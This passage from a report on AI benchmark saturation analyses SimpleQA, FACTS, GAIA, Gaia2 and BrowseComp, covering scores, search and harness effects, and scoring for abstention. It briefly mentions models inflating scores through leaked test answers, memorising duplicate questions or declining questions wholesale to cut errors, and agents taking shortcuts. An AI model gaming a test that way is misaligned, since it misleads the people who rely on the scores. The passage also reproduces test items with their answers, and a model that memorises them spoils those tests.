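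A single snapshot also can't show how quickly a benchmark saturated, which is what the hypotheses are about. Testing them would require following the same benchmarks over time. Old leaderboards can also stop changing because developers no longer use them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no scores for MATH-500 or MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. It adds that developers may leave out a benchmark for cost or marketing reasons, so an absent score doesn't prove saturation.

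The study's slides call it a myth that private tests resist saturation. The data are too thin to support that claim, because only eight or four of the benchmarks were private, depending on the version of the paper. Even with eight, if half were saturated, the 95% interval for the true saturation rate would run from about 16% to 84%. Secrecy could help a great deal or not at all, and a sample this small probably couldn't show which.

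The index is also a poor way to detect whether a model has seen a test's answers, which private questions are meant to prevent. If one developer's model has seen the answers to a public test, its score may rise well above the others. This widens the gap between the top five and lowers the index, so the test looks less saturated because one score is inflated. Private questions can therefore be worth having even if they don't change the index.

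The comparison of answer formats is more reliable because it covers 28 closed-ended and 31 open-ended benchmarks of similar age. It gives benchmark builders little reason to expect that replacing multiple-choice questions with written answers will, by itself, make a test last longer. The result for templates is less clear because only 14 benchmarks used them, and a p-value of 0.10 does not rule out a moderate effect.

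### When saturation is good news

If a benchmark accurately measures a well-defined skill, models that score near its ceiling have probably mastered that skill. A buyer who needs a system to look up single facts may only need to know that the top five models can all do so, not how they rank, and can then choose the cheapest.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* treats saturation as neutral in itself. It becomes a problem when models score alike because the test is too short or too narrow to show how they differ. The researchers' slides describe saturation on a test with known flaws as the worst case, because people may wrongly conclude that the test has settled what models can do. Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented problems, such as wrong reference answers or questions that had leaked into training data. These 40 were more often saturated than the rest but also about 20 months older on average,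 so the study can't show whether the flaws contributed to saturation.

A benchmark can remain useful after its scores stop separating models. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study led by Nitya Nadgir, examines CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the computational results of scientific papers. It argues that retiring a saturated benchmark and replacing it with a harder one gives too much weight to accuracy. The same tasks can still show whether agents take shortcuts, how efficient and reliable they are, and how much of their success comes from the model and how much from the harness. They can also show whether an agent's skill carries over to unfamiliar tasks, and how much people gain from working with the agent.

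## Single-fact questions: SimpleQA and the effect of search

SimpleQA is nearly useless for ranking strong models that can search the web, but it still separates them clearly when they answer from memory, as OpenAI intended. Five models compared in February 2026 scored between 28% and 74% without search. With search, the questions test whether a model can look something up, and GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, already scored 88% in March 2025.

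### How OpenAI built the test

Wei and colleagues at OpenAI hired human annotators to browse the web and write short questions for SimpleQA. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Another asks which US television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* (KVOS-TV). Every question had to be answerable by the end of 2023, so that models trained at different times could be compared fairly. Two annotators had to agree on a stable, indisputable answer, and sources had to come from at least two websites. This left 4,326 questions, and OpenAI estimated that about 3% were faulty.

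The questions also had to be hard for existing models. The annotator saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to write a new question if all four were correct. Toward the end, OpenAI replaced one of the four with the weaker GPT-3.5, which let in some easier questions that could distinguish between small models. This filter selected facts that models recalled badly, but those facts could still be easy to find, since an annotator had just found each one on the web.

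In the first closed-book tests, in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview got 42.7% right, GPT-4o 38.2%, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus 23.5% and GPT-4o mini 8.6%. Claude's low score showed that the questions were also hard for models that OpenAI had not used to select them.

### The same questions with search

OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025) announced a search tool for developers and reported that GPT-4o scored 90% on SimpleQA with it. GPT-4.5, a larger model, scored 63% without search, according to *OpenAI pushes AI agent capabilities with new developer API* (2025). Later that year, DeepSeek reported that two of its models scored about 97% when they could use tools.

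| Model | SimpleQA, closed-book | SimpleQA, with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 26.3% | 96.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 27.0% | 97.1% |

DeepSeek's closed-book figures come from Wizwand's *Factuality on SimpleQA*, a collection of published results. They are for the base models, before the training that turns them into assistants, so those two rows are a rougher comparison.

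Search cut GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4o mini from 29.6 percentage points to about two. Only part of that narrowing is because the same advantage in ability adds fewer points when scores are near 100%. Without search, GPT-4o's odds of a correct answer were about 6.6 times GPT-4o mini's. If that ratio had held with search, GPT-4o mini would have scored about 58% instead of 88%. The models differed mostly in what they remembered, and search made that difference matter much less.

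A two-point gap on 4,326 questions is about three standard errors, so SimpleQA could rank those two models even with search. DeepSeek's two models are 0.3 points apart, which is less than one standard error. They can hardly score much higher, because about 3% of the questions are faulty. But DeepSeek had trained the second model to match the first as closely as possible, so this pair alone doesn't prove that the test is saturated.

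In February 2026, Wizwand's *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA* listed closed-book scores for five models: Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 at 74.0%, Gemini 3 Pro at 69.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 54.0%, GPT-5 at 51.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 28.0%. A close relative of DeepSeek-V3.2 had scored 97.1% with search, so a model that remembers few of these facts can still look up almost all of them.

Developers don't always make clear whether a model used search to get its SimpleQA score. In *SimpleQA Scores Are WAY off*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user asked a developer to remove a search-enabled score because nearly all models score about the same with search. The developer replied that SimpleQA was meant to test memory, but that its accurate answers also made it suitable for testing web tools, and that OpenAI had used it that way too. A search-enabled score can show that a system looks up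 facts reliably, but it is of little use for telling which model is better. It also needs to be labeled as search-enabled, since 60% would be a good score from memory but a poor one with search.

### Why looking up the answer is easy

The argument that search makes single-fact questions easy depends on four premises:

1. The question names its subject.
2. One search query finds a page with the answer.
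3. The answer appears in the page's text.
4. Any competent model can read it from there.

If all four hold, a stronger model cannot do better than a weaker one. The remaining errors come mainly from the search engine, the reference answers and the grader.

SimpleQA satisfies these premises unusually well, partly because of the rules that make it easy to grade. To have only one defensible answer, a question must specify details such as the award, the year and the kind of answer wanted, which also make good search terms. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, so the right page is usually easy to find. About 72% of the answers are dates, people or numbers, which pages tend to state outright. In a revised set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, Haas and colleagues classified only 3.7% as needing reasoning and 7.3% as needing several steps, such as finding the age gap between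 the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife.

GPT-4o mini's 88% suggests that even a weak model can find most answers in the search results. Tavily, a company that sells web search to AI developers, relies on this to compare search engines. It sends each engine one query per question, passes excerpts from up to ten results to the same small model, GPT-5.4 Mini, and grades the answer. Because the model stays the same, differences in score reflect the search engines. Tavily has a commercial interest in claiming that search quality is now the limiting factor, but this is a sensible use of a test that no longer ranks models well.

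### Single-fact questions that stay hard

A question can ask for one fact and still break any of the first three premises.

One way to make a question harder to search for is to describe its subject instead of naming it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) did this with questions about obscure subjects on Wikipedia. For example, "John Lennon" might become "Yoko Ono's spouse". The Gemini models available at the time answered 30% correctly without search and 38% with it, whereas search raised GPT-4o's score on SimpleQA from 38% to 90%. The comparison is loose because the models and topics differ, but search helps much less when the model must first work out what to search for.

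A question can also name its subject but contain a mistake. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes a February 2026 study in which Mirac Suzgun and colleagues asked six search-enabled models questions about same-day BBC News reports in six languages. In one version, they put one false detail into each question and added the option "insufficient information to answer". xAI's Grok 4 scored 70%. GPT-5 scored 19%, barely better than random guessing among the six options.

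The language of a question affects whether a search finds the right page. On the unaltered questions, the top four of the six models scored between 90.4% and 95.6%, but all six did worst in Hindi, averaging 79.3%. They often relied on English sources for Hindi questions. Languages with far fewer pages online than Hindi may well be harder. Across the study, 38.8% of errors came from failing to retrieve a useful article, and 32.7% from finding a relevant article that didn't answer the question.

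These news questions separated the models much better than SimpleQA does with search. Gemini 3 Flash led with 95.6%, followed by GPT-5 with 85% and GPT-4o mini with 69%. When the researchers removed the answer options, scores fell by 11 to 22 points and the order stayed the same. Some of the gap may come from the models' different search tools. Gemini 3 Flash had also written the questions, which may have helped it.

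Sometimes the answer is online but not as searchable text. A scanned newspaper may contain a name that no search engine has indexed, so the model has to find the scan another way and read the image. Cheng and colleagues asked human writers for questions whose answers were either missing from the first page of search results or not available anywhere as ready-made text. One question was how many solo studio albums the most-followed person on Instagram in 2017 had released before reaching that position. To get the answer, two, a model has to identify the person and then count the albums.

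The four premises therefore explain why SimpleQA saturated quickly, but they don't hold for every question with a one-fact answer. Benchmark builders can keep the answers short and make the facts harder to find, or they can test systems without search.

### SimpleQA Verified: a cleaner memory test

SimpleQA Verified, by Haas and colleagues at Google, is a set of 1,000 questions from the original SimpleQA that models answer without search or other tools. The original had many near-duplicates, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Learning those dates alone could raise a model's score by up to 2.7 points. The researchers removed such repetition, balanced the topics and corrected faulty reference answers. They also dropped questions whose source websites restrict how AI companies use their content. The corrections made the test easier, so they then removed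 73 questions that leading models answered correctly.

Using a quarter as many questions roughly doubles the standard error, although near-duplicates had already made the original less precise than its length suggested. The differences between models are large enough for this not to matter much. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares six models on SimpleQA Verified and gives scores for four of them on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing real software bugs:

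| Model | SimpleQA Verified | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.6% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.9% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.3% | not reported |
| GLM-5.1 | 38.1% | not reported |
| Kimi K2.6 | 36.9% | 80.2% |

The four models with both scores are within 0.6 points of each other at fixing bugs but 38.7 points apart on SimpleQA Verified. SimpleQA Verified separates these models well, but it measures only how well they recall facts from memory. *DeepSeek-V4* attributes part of the difference to size, since models with more parameters retain more facts from training. At maximum reasoning effort, DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash scored 34.1%, against 57.9% for V4-Pro. Reasoning also helps with recall. V4-Pro scored 45.0% when it answered without reasoning first.

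Google's models have improved quickly on this test. Google DeepMind (2025) reported a rise from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* reports scores of 34.9% for GPT-5.1 and 29.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Some of these gaps reflect willingness to guess as well as memory. The research organization Epoch AI, which runs its own tests on SimpleQA Verified, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In August 2026, Epoch began telling every model that this was a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. Among the models it retested, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch retired its earlier scores, and the new ones measure memory better but no longer show whether a model declines questions it can't answer.

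### FACTS Search: a harder lookup test

Google's FACTS suite has separate tests for memory and search. The search test, FACTS Search, contains 1,884 questions with short answers. Every model uses the same search engine, Brave, so differences between search engines can't explain the results. The test excludes questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer from memory.

About half of the questions replace the subject with a description. Others require following several links through Google's database of facts (which film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first?) or combining several Wikipedia articles, for example to add up three boxers' birth years. Most look like single-fact questions, with short answers that are easy to grade, but reading one page is no longer enough to answer them.

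Gemini 3 Pro led the first FACTS Search results, in December 2025, with 83.8%. GPT-5 followed with 77.7%, a gap of nearly five standard errors, and the lowest of the 15 models scored 60.0%. On the suite's memory test, FACTS Parametric, the same models ranged from about 16% to 76%. GPT-5 mini scored 16.0% there and 67.9% on FACTS Search. The two tests use different questions, but the results match the pattern on SimpleQA, where search helps models with poor recall most and brings the scores closer together.

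By March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led FACTS Search with 85.56%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). The test may soon stop separating the top systems. Google cut the error rate by 55% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and another 55% cut from Gemini 3 Pro's error rate would raise the score to about 93%.

### Abstention and calibration

Because accuracy treats wrong answers and admissions of ignorance alike, two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how often they mislead their users. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The table adds two pairs from Cheng and colleagues, with the share of wrong answers calculated as the remainder:

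| Test | Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 52% | 26% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 24% | 1% | 75% |
| FACTS Parametric | GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 16.4% |
| FACTS Parametric | Grok 4 Fast | 15.7% | 14.4% | 69.9% |
| FACTS Search | Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 4.4% | 11.8% |
| FACTS Search | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.8% | 22.2% | 8.0% |

One way to include this in a score, which Wei and colleagues describe, is to give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −p for a wrong answer:

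score = correct − p × wrong.

If a model estimates that its answer has probability q of being right, the expected score for giving it is q − p(1 − q) points, where p is the number of points lost for a wrong answer. The model should therefore answer only if q is greater than p / (1 + p). This threshold is 50% when p = 1 and 90% when p = 9.

The choice of p can change which model scores higher. On SimpleQA, o4-mini beats GPT-5-thinking-mini by two points when wrong answers carry no penalty, but any p above about 0.04 reverses the order. With p = 1, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4 and o4-mini −51. On FACTS Search, Claude Sonnet 4.5 overtakes Gemini 3 Pro once the penalty for a wrong answer is about 3.7 times the credit for a correct one. That penalty might be reasonable in medicine or law, but it is much too high for casual trivia.

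Many developers instead report an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. It penalizes wrong answers only lightly, because a guess raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 56% therefore gains, on average, from any answer with more than a 28% chance of being right.

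Declining makes a model more accurate on the questions it does answer only if it declines the ones it is more likely to get wrong. To do this well, it needs to be calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Answers given with 75% confidence, for example, should be correct 75% of the time. When Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence, all of them overstated it, though larger models did so less. They also asked each question 100 times and found that answers a model gave more often were more likely to be correct. For o1-preview, an answer's frequency roughly matched its chance of being correct.

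How often a model declines to answer is easier to change than its calibration. Epoch's experiment shows that a few sentences of instruction can almost eliminate declining, so comparisons between models are fair only if all of them get the same instructions. A model can also easily lower its error rate by refusing to answer, and one that declined every question would rank first unless the ranking required a minimum share of correct answers. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that this unreleased Google model had the lowest rate of false answers on another factual test, AA-Omniscience, among models that got at least 45% of the questions right.

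Allowing models to abstain does little to separate them on SimpleQA with search, though. At 97% accuracy, only about 130 questions are left to decline or get wrong, and many of those may be faulty. Repeating questions can reveal differences that a single attempt hides. A model that is right 99.9% of the time has about a 90% chance of answering the same question correctly 100 times in a row, while one that is right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance. Google DeepMind's new Humanity's First Exam measures the share of easy questions that a model gets right every time. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that another company's model has the best score, 92.4%.

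## Difficulty from more steps: GAIA

A model with a search engine can usually answer a single-fact question with one lookup. GAIA, a 2023 benchmark of everyday assistant tasks, is harder because it requires several lookups in a row, often along with reading an image or spreadsheet or doing some arithmetic. A mistake at any step usually makes the answer wrong. Mialon and colleagues, who created GAIA, wanted tasks that are simple in concept but tedious to carry out, because models were already doing well on tests that people find hard, such as law and medical exams. In 2023, GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%, compared with 92% for people, but by June 2026 the best system had reached 93%.

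### What the tasks require

One Level 3 question, from the hardest group, starts with NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for January 21, 2006, which shows two astronauts, one much smaller than the other. It asks which member of the smaller astronaut's NASA group had spent the least time in space by August 2023, ignoring anyone who never flew, and how many minutes that was. A solver has to:

1. Find the picture, which shows Alan Bean on the Moon during Apollo 12.
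2. Notice that the smaller figure is the photographer, Pete Conrad, reflected in Bean's visor.
3. Find Conrad's group, the nine astronauts NASA selected in 1962.
4. Look up how long each of them spent in space.
5. Leave out Elliot See, who died before flying.
6. Pick the shortest time, which is Ed White's single flight on Gemini 4.
7. Convert four days, one hour and 56 minutes to 5,876 minutes.
8. Write the surname and the number in the required format.

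No step needs expertise. But a solver who takes the smaller figure for Bean will look up the wrong group, and nothing later in the task reveals the mistake. (Formatting is a hazard too: the question asks for a comma in the number, but the paper prints the reference answer as "White; 5876".)

Annotators wrote most questions by combining sources such as Wikipedia pages, and had to make sure the answer did not appear online in plain text. Two other annotators then answered each of the 623 draft questions. About 68% of the drafts passed as written, but only 47% of the Level 3 drafts did. The team repaired or dropped the drafts that did not pass. Each finished question took about two hours to produce.

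The three levels depend on how many steps and tools the annotators used:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 146 | 245 | 75 |
| Typical steps | up to 5 | about 5 to 10 | any number |
| Typical tools | none or one | several | any number |
| People's average time | 6.8 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 17.7 minutes |
| People's score | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
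| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| First page of search results | 7.4% | 0% | 0% |

These boundaries are loose. One Level 1 question asks for the enrollment of a clinical trial on acne, but an annotator took eight steps to answer it.

Both headline scores are somewhat generous. The human score comes from the annotators who checked the questions, and GAIA includes a question only if at least one of its two checkers got it right. The researchers chose GPT-4's plugins by hand to suit each question.

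### The arithmetic of chained steps

If a task has n steps and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing the whole task is

P(success) = pⁿ.

A system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 35% of ten-step tasks, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 90% of them.

| Chance that a step fails | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7.8% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
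| 20% | 32.8% | 10.7% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 59.0% | 34.9% | 12.2% |
| 5% | 77.4% | 59.9% | 35.8% |
| 2.5% | 88.1% | 77.6% | 60.3% |
| 1% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 81.8% |

This is why models can score near zero on a multi-step test and then solve most of it a few years later. Suppose a model's failure rate per step starts at 40% and halves every year. Its score on ten-step tasks starts at 0.6% and rises to 11%, 35%, 60% and 78% over the next four years. The model improves steadily, but its score is still low after one year, and after three it solves most of the tasks. A score near zero on a long task is therefore poor evidence that the ability is far off.

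The formula fits GPT-4's first results well. If tasks at the three levels take 5, 10 and 20 steps, GPT-4's 30.3% at Level 1 implies that it got each step right 79% of the time, which predicts 9.2% at Level 2 and 0.8% at Level 3. It scored 9.7% and 0%. The step counts are guesses, so the close match is partly luck. For people, the same calculation predicts 88% at Level 2 and 78% at Level 3, but they scored 92% and 87%, perhaps because they noticed and fixed some of their mistakes.

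The formula assumes that every step is necessary and equally hard, that steps fail independently, and that the system never recovers from a failure. Real tasks break all of these assumptions. If steps never fail in half the tasks and fail 20% of the time in the other half, the average failure rate is 10%, but the system completes 55% of ten-step tasks instead of the 35% the formula gives. A system can also skip steps. One GAIA question is about where a set of Vietnamese specimens described in a 2010 paper ended up. GPT-4 with browsing needed only one search, because the title of a catalog in the results included the name of the city, St. Petersburg.

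Recovery makes the biggest difference. Suppose that an agent notices a failed step with probability c and then tries it once more. Its chance of getting past each step rises to

p′ = p + (1 − p)cp.

With p = 0.90, an agent that notices half its failures and retries each of those steps once completes 94.5% of steps and 57% of ten-step tasks. If it notices all of them, it completes 99% of steps and 90% of tasks, the same as an agent that fails a tenth as often and never checks. These figures are a best case because they assume a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, and a model that misreads a photograph once may well misread it again.

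Evidence from other agent tests is consistent with this. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used a language model to analyze agents' records on three benchmarks of web assistance and scientific programming. Agents that fixed an error partway through were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, and those that explicitly checked their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. Part of this difference may be because easier tasks are also easier to check.

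### From 15% to 93%

GAIA's builders published the answers to 165 questions, the validation set, and withheld the answers to the other 301, the test set. Scores on the two sets are not directly comparable because anyone can look up the validation answers or tune a system on them.

On the hidden test questions, the software company Trase took the lead in September 2024 with 35.55% and reached 66.78% in 2025. It attributed the gain partly to finding network errors that had caused wrong answers, so some of the progress came from more reliable infrastructure rather than better models. The highest score on the official GAIA leaderboard is 93.36%, set in June 2026 by CustomGPT.ai with a system that combines GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and two smaller models. In its announcement, *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026), the company reports that the system solved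 281 of 301 tasks and scored 89.80% at Level 3. The leaderboard lists 87.76% at Level 3, which is one fewer correct answer, but only the company's figure is consistent with the total score.

The top of that leaderboard no longer separates systems. Steel.dev lists six other entries between 90.37% and 92.36%, and the lowest is about 1.3 standard errors behind the leader. The leader's scores at each level are also similar to people's scores. How much higher scores can go depends on how many of the reference answers are wrong.

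OpenAI's Deep Research scored 67.36% on the public validation questions, according to Hugging Face's *What is GAIA?* Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, later reached 74.55% on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run by a team at Princeton University. The best combination in a controlled 2026 study by Jason Starace scored about 85% on Levels 1 and 2; the study left out Level 3.

The higher scores on the hidden questions come from different systems than the scores on the public ones. Steel.dev notes that the top leaderboard entries are usually ensembles or agents that coordinate several models, while the controlled comparisons run one model at a time in a fairly plain harness.

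### How much the harness matters

The Princeton team built its leaderboard to compare models, harnesses and costs under the same conditions. For the 2025 paper, Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000. For GAIA, they used one harness, Hugging Face's Open Deep Research. The leaderboard now also includes results from the team's own general-purpose harness on the same 165 public questions.

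The leaderboard's page *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)* gives that model 74.55% in the general-purpose harness and 30.91% in Open Deep Research, where it also cost two and a half times as much to run. The table adds other models from the pages *GAIA Benchmark* and *HF Open Deep Research*, and from the home page of the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*:

| Model | General-purpose harness | Open Deep Research |
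|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.55% | 30.91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, high reasoning | 70.9% | 30.91% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, high reasoning | 68.5% | 25.45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning | 64.24% | 35.76% |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 58.18% | 47.88% |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 54.55% | 55.76% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.36% | 28.48% |

The choice of harness even changes which model scores higher. With high reasoning, o4-mini trails Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 20 points in one harness and leads it by 25 in the other. Both gaps are about four standard errors or more, so a researcher using either harness alone would have reported that one model was clearly better.

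A 44-point difference probably isn't typical. Sonnet 4.5 did worse in Open Deep Research than much weaker models, which suggests that the model and the harness were a poor fit or that something broke. Kapoor and colleagues warn that harnesses can fail silently and make a model look worse than it is. The results are also dated, because the team has stopped adding new models to the leaderboard.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five newer models in three harnesses, also called scaffolds. The study registered its hypotheses in advance and used the 139 public questions at Levels 1 and 2, with three attempts at each. In the simplest harness, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In another, it writes a plan and then carries it out. In the most elaborate, the same model serves as a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews the work.

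The harness made the largest difference for Claude Opus 4.7 at Level 2, where the model scored 56% with the simplest harness and 84% with the three-role one. These scores exclude runs that crashed because of a software fault on Anthropic's side. When those runs are counted as wrong answers, the gap between Opus's best and worst harnesses is 14 points, compared with only 6 for GPT-5.5.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. Among Anthropic's models this held at Level 1, but at Level 2 Opus, the strongest, gained the most. One possible reason is that the more complex harnesses helped agents recover from failed tool calls. When a call failed during a Level 2 task, agents still got the right answer 38% of the time in the simplest harness, 51% in the one with a separate plan and 57% in the one with a rater. Agents with a plan also made only about 6 tool calls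 per task, compared with 22 in the simplest harness. However, the simplest harness had a different web tool from the other two, so it is unclear from the study how much of its disadvantage came from the lack of planning.

With each model in its best harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86% at Level 2, Opus 84% and GPT-5.5 82%. On 86 questions, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Among leading models, GAIA scores now depend more on how well the harness suits the model than on which model is better.

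### Was solving GAIA a milestone?

Mialon and colleagues claimed that solving GAIA would be a milestone in AI research. More boldly, they claimed that a system that solved it would arguably count as a "competent" general AI, and that artificial general intelligence depends on matching the average person's robustness on questions like these. They also proposed judging such a system as a "t-AGI", a system that beats most human experts on most tasks when the experts have time t. For GAIA, t would be about 6 to 17 minutes.

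The modest claim has held up well. In 2023 GPT-4 with plugins solved no Level 3 tasks, and less than three years later a system solved nearly 90% of the hidden Level 3 tasks. These tasks take people almost 18 minutes on average and involve looking things up, checking them and calculating a result, which is a large part of ordinary office work.

GAIA scores don't show that a system is a t-AGI. A t-AGI has to beat experts at most tasks, but GAIA compares systems with non-experts on 466 questions, all in English. The test's builders also deliberately left out actions that change the world, so an agent can answer every question without sending a message or booking a meeting.

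The argument centered on robustness, and the evidence for that is mixed at best. The same model's score can change by dozens of points when the software around it changes. Mialon and colleagues distinguished a system that never fails from one that fails 1% of the time and still needs a person to watch it. The leading system fails about 7% of the time on tasks that teams have been tuning for since 2023.

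### Gaia2: acting instead of answering

Hugging Face's *Gaia2 and ARE* (2025), which announced a successor to GAIA, reported that by September 2025 GAIA's easiest levels had become too easy and its hardest questions were nearly solved. The successor's designers, two of whom also designed GAIA, changed the agent's task rather than writing longer chains of steps.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,120 scenarios on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar, shopping and cabs. Annotators wrote 800 of them. The other 320 come from altering 160 of those in two ways, once by adding random tool failures and distracting events, and once by having other agents control the apps. The simulated clock keeps running while the model thinks, and new events can arrive at any moment. In one scenario, the agent asks colleagues who is supposed to order a cab, and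 must order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes.

The grader compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message, with the actions that the annotators specified. Agents can read any amount without penalty. On 450 runs labeled by people, the grader agreed with the labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language model judging alone.

OpenAI's GPT-5, set to high reasoning, had the best overall score, 42.1%, but its results varied greatly by type of task:

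| Type of task | GPT-5, high reasoning | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 79.6% | 59.8% |
| Carrying out instructions | 69.2% | 57.9% |
| Handling ambiguous requests | 51.9% | 24.2% |
| Adapting to new events | 40.4% | 38.1% |
| Coping with failures and distractions | 35.4% | 27.7% |
| Working through other agents | 17.9% | 27.9% |
| Acting on time | 0.0% | 8.1% |

Search, the skill closest to what GAIA tests, was already the easiest part. GPT-5 scored zero on timed tasks largely because it was slow. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock while models were reasoning, its score rose to 34.4%. Longer reasoning helped GPT-5 on most of the other tasks but made it miss deadlines on the timed ones, so a single ranking by ability fits these results poorly.

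GAIA's designers chose the open web partly because closed environments may only test how well an agent has learned one set of tools. Gaia2 is a closed environment, so it may have this weakness. Unlike GAIA, it also doesn't test whether an agent can find things on the real web.

Gaia2's low scores are weak evidence of how well the systems of late 2026 would do. Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* has no entries from after September 2025, and its top score is still 42.1%. Froger and colleagues expect models trained with automatic checks like Gaia2's own to eventually solve it too.

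## Difficulty from answers that are hard to find: BrowseComp

A GAIA task may take ten steps, but the first is usually obvious because the question names something specific, such as a dated picture or a particular clinical trial. BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, has 1,266 questions without such a starting point. Each gives several vague clues and asks for one short fact. The best score at release was 51.5%. By October 2026, it was 92.1% for a single agent and 93.3% for a team of agents.

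### Inverted questions

The writer of an inverted question starts with the answer. They pick an obscure page, gather several facts connected with its subject, and make each one too vague to identify the subject by itself.

Suppose a question writer finds a 1990s paper on seabirds whose authors counted nests from a boat called the *Marigold*. The writer might ask, "A seabird paper from the 1990s thanks a lighthouse keeper, and one of its authors later became a mayor. What was the researchers' boat called?" If 10,000 papers fit the topic and the decade, going through them at two minutes each takes about 333 hours. Checking one suggested paper takes a few minutes, since it only requires reading the acknowledgments and looking up the authors.

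The clues identify the paper only in combination. If one paper in 100 has a lighthouse keeper in its acknowledgments and one in 100 has an author who became a mayor, each clue alone leaves about 100 candidates, but together they leave about one if the clues are unrelated. A single search rarely combines them, because the acknowledgment is in the paper and the author's political career is on some town's website. The difficulty of an inverted question also depends partly on the search tool. A tool that searches the full text of every paper for "lighthouse keeper" would cut the reading from 333 hours to just over three.

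By contrast, a SimpleQA question names its subject, and even a FACTS Search description such as "Yoko Ono's spouse" points to one person.

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured how hard it is to find the answers to BrowseComp's questions by searching. They entered whole questions as queries over a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. BM25, a standard method that matches words and gives rare ones more weight, returned only 1.4% of the pages with the answer in its first five results. The best of the five methods they tried returned 18.5% in its first five results and 55.8% in its first 100.

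Reading the pages is much easier than finding them. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the relevant documents, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 14.6% when it had to search with BM25.

A grader can compare a short answer with the reference answer almost instantly, but confirming an answer from evidence takes longer. Fourteen students spent over 400 hours checking 1,005 BrowseComp questions for the study, about 24 minutes per question, even though they had the answers and a model's list of supporting pages. They rejected 175 of the questions, most often because they couldn't find enough evidence. Even a successful check shows only that an answer fits the clues, and proving that no other answer fits could take as long as the original search.

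### From half solved to over 90%

The table tracks the scores of leading systems, excluding teams of agents. The first two scores come from Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, a collection of results from November 2025, and most of the others come from Steel.dev and LLM Reference.

| Date | System | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research | 51.5% |
| By November 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 68.9% |
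| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 77.9% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 90.1% |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 91.2% |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 92.1% |

Progress on BrowseComp has slowed more than would be expected just from scores nearing 100%. The odds of a correct answer rose nearly sixfold in ten months, from about 1 to 1 in April 2025 to 6 to 1 in February 2026. Over the next eight months they slightly less than doubled, to about 12 to 1. Faulty questions could cause a slowdown like this by lowering the highest score a system can reach.

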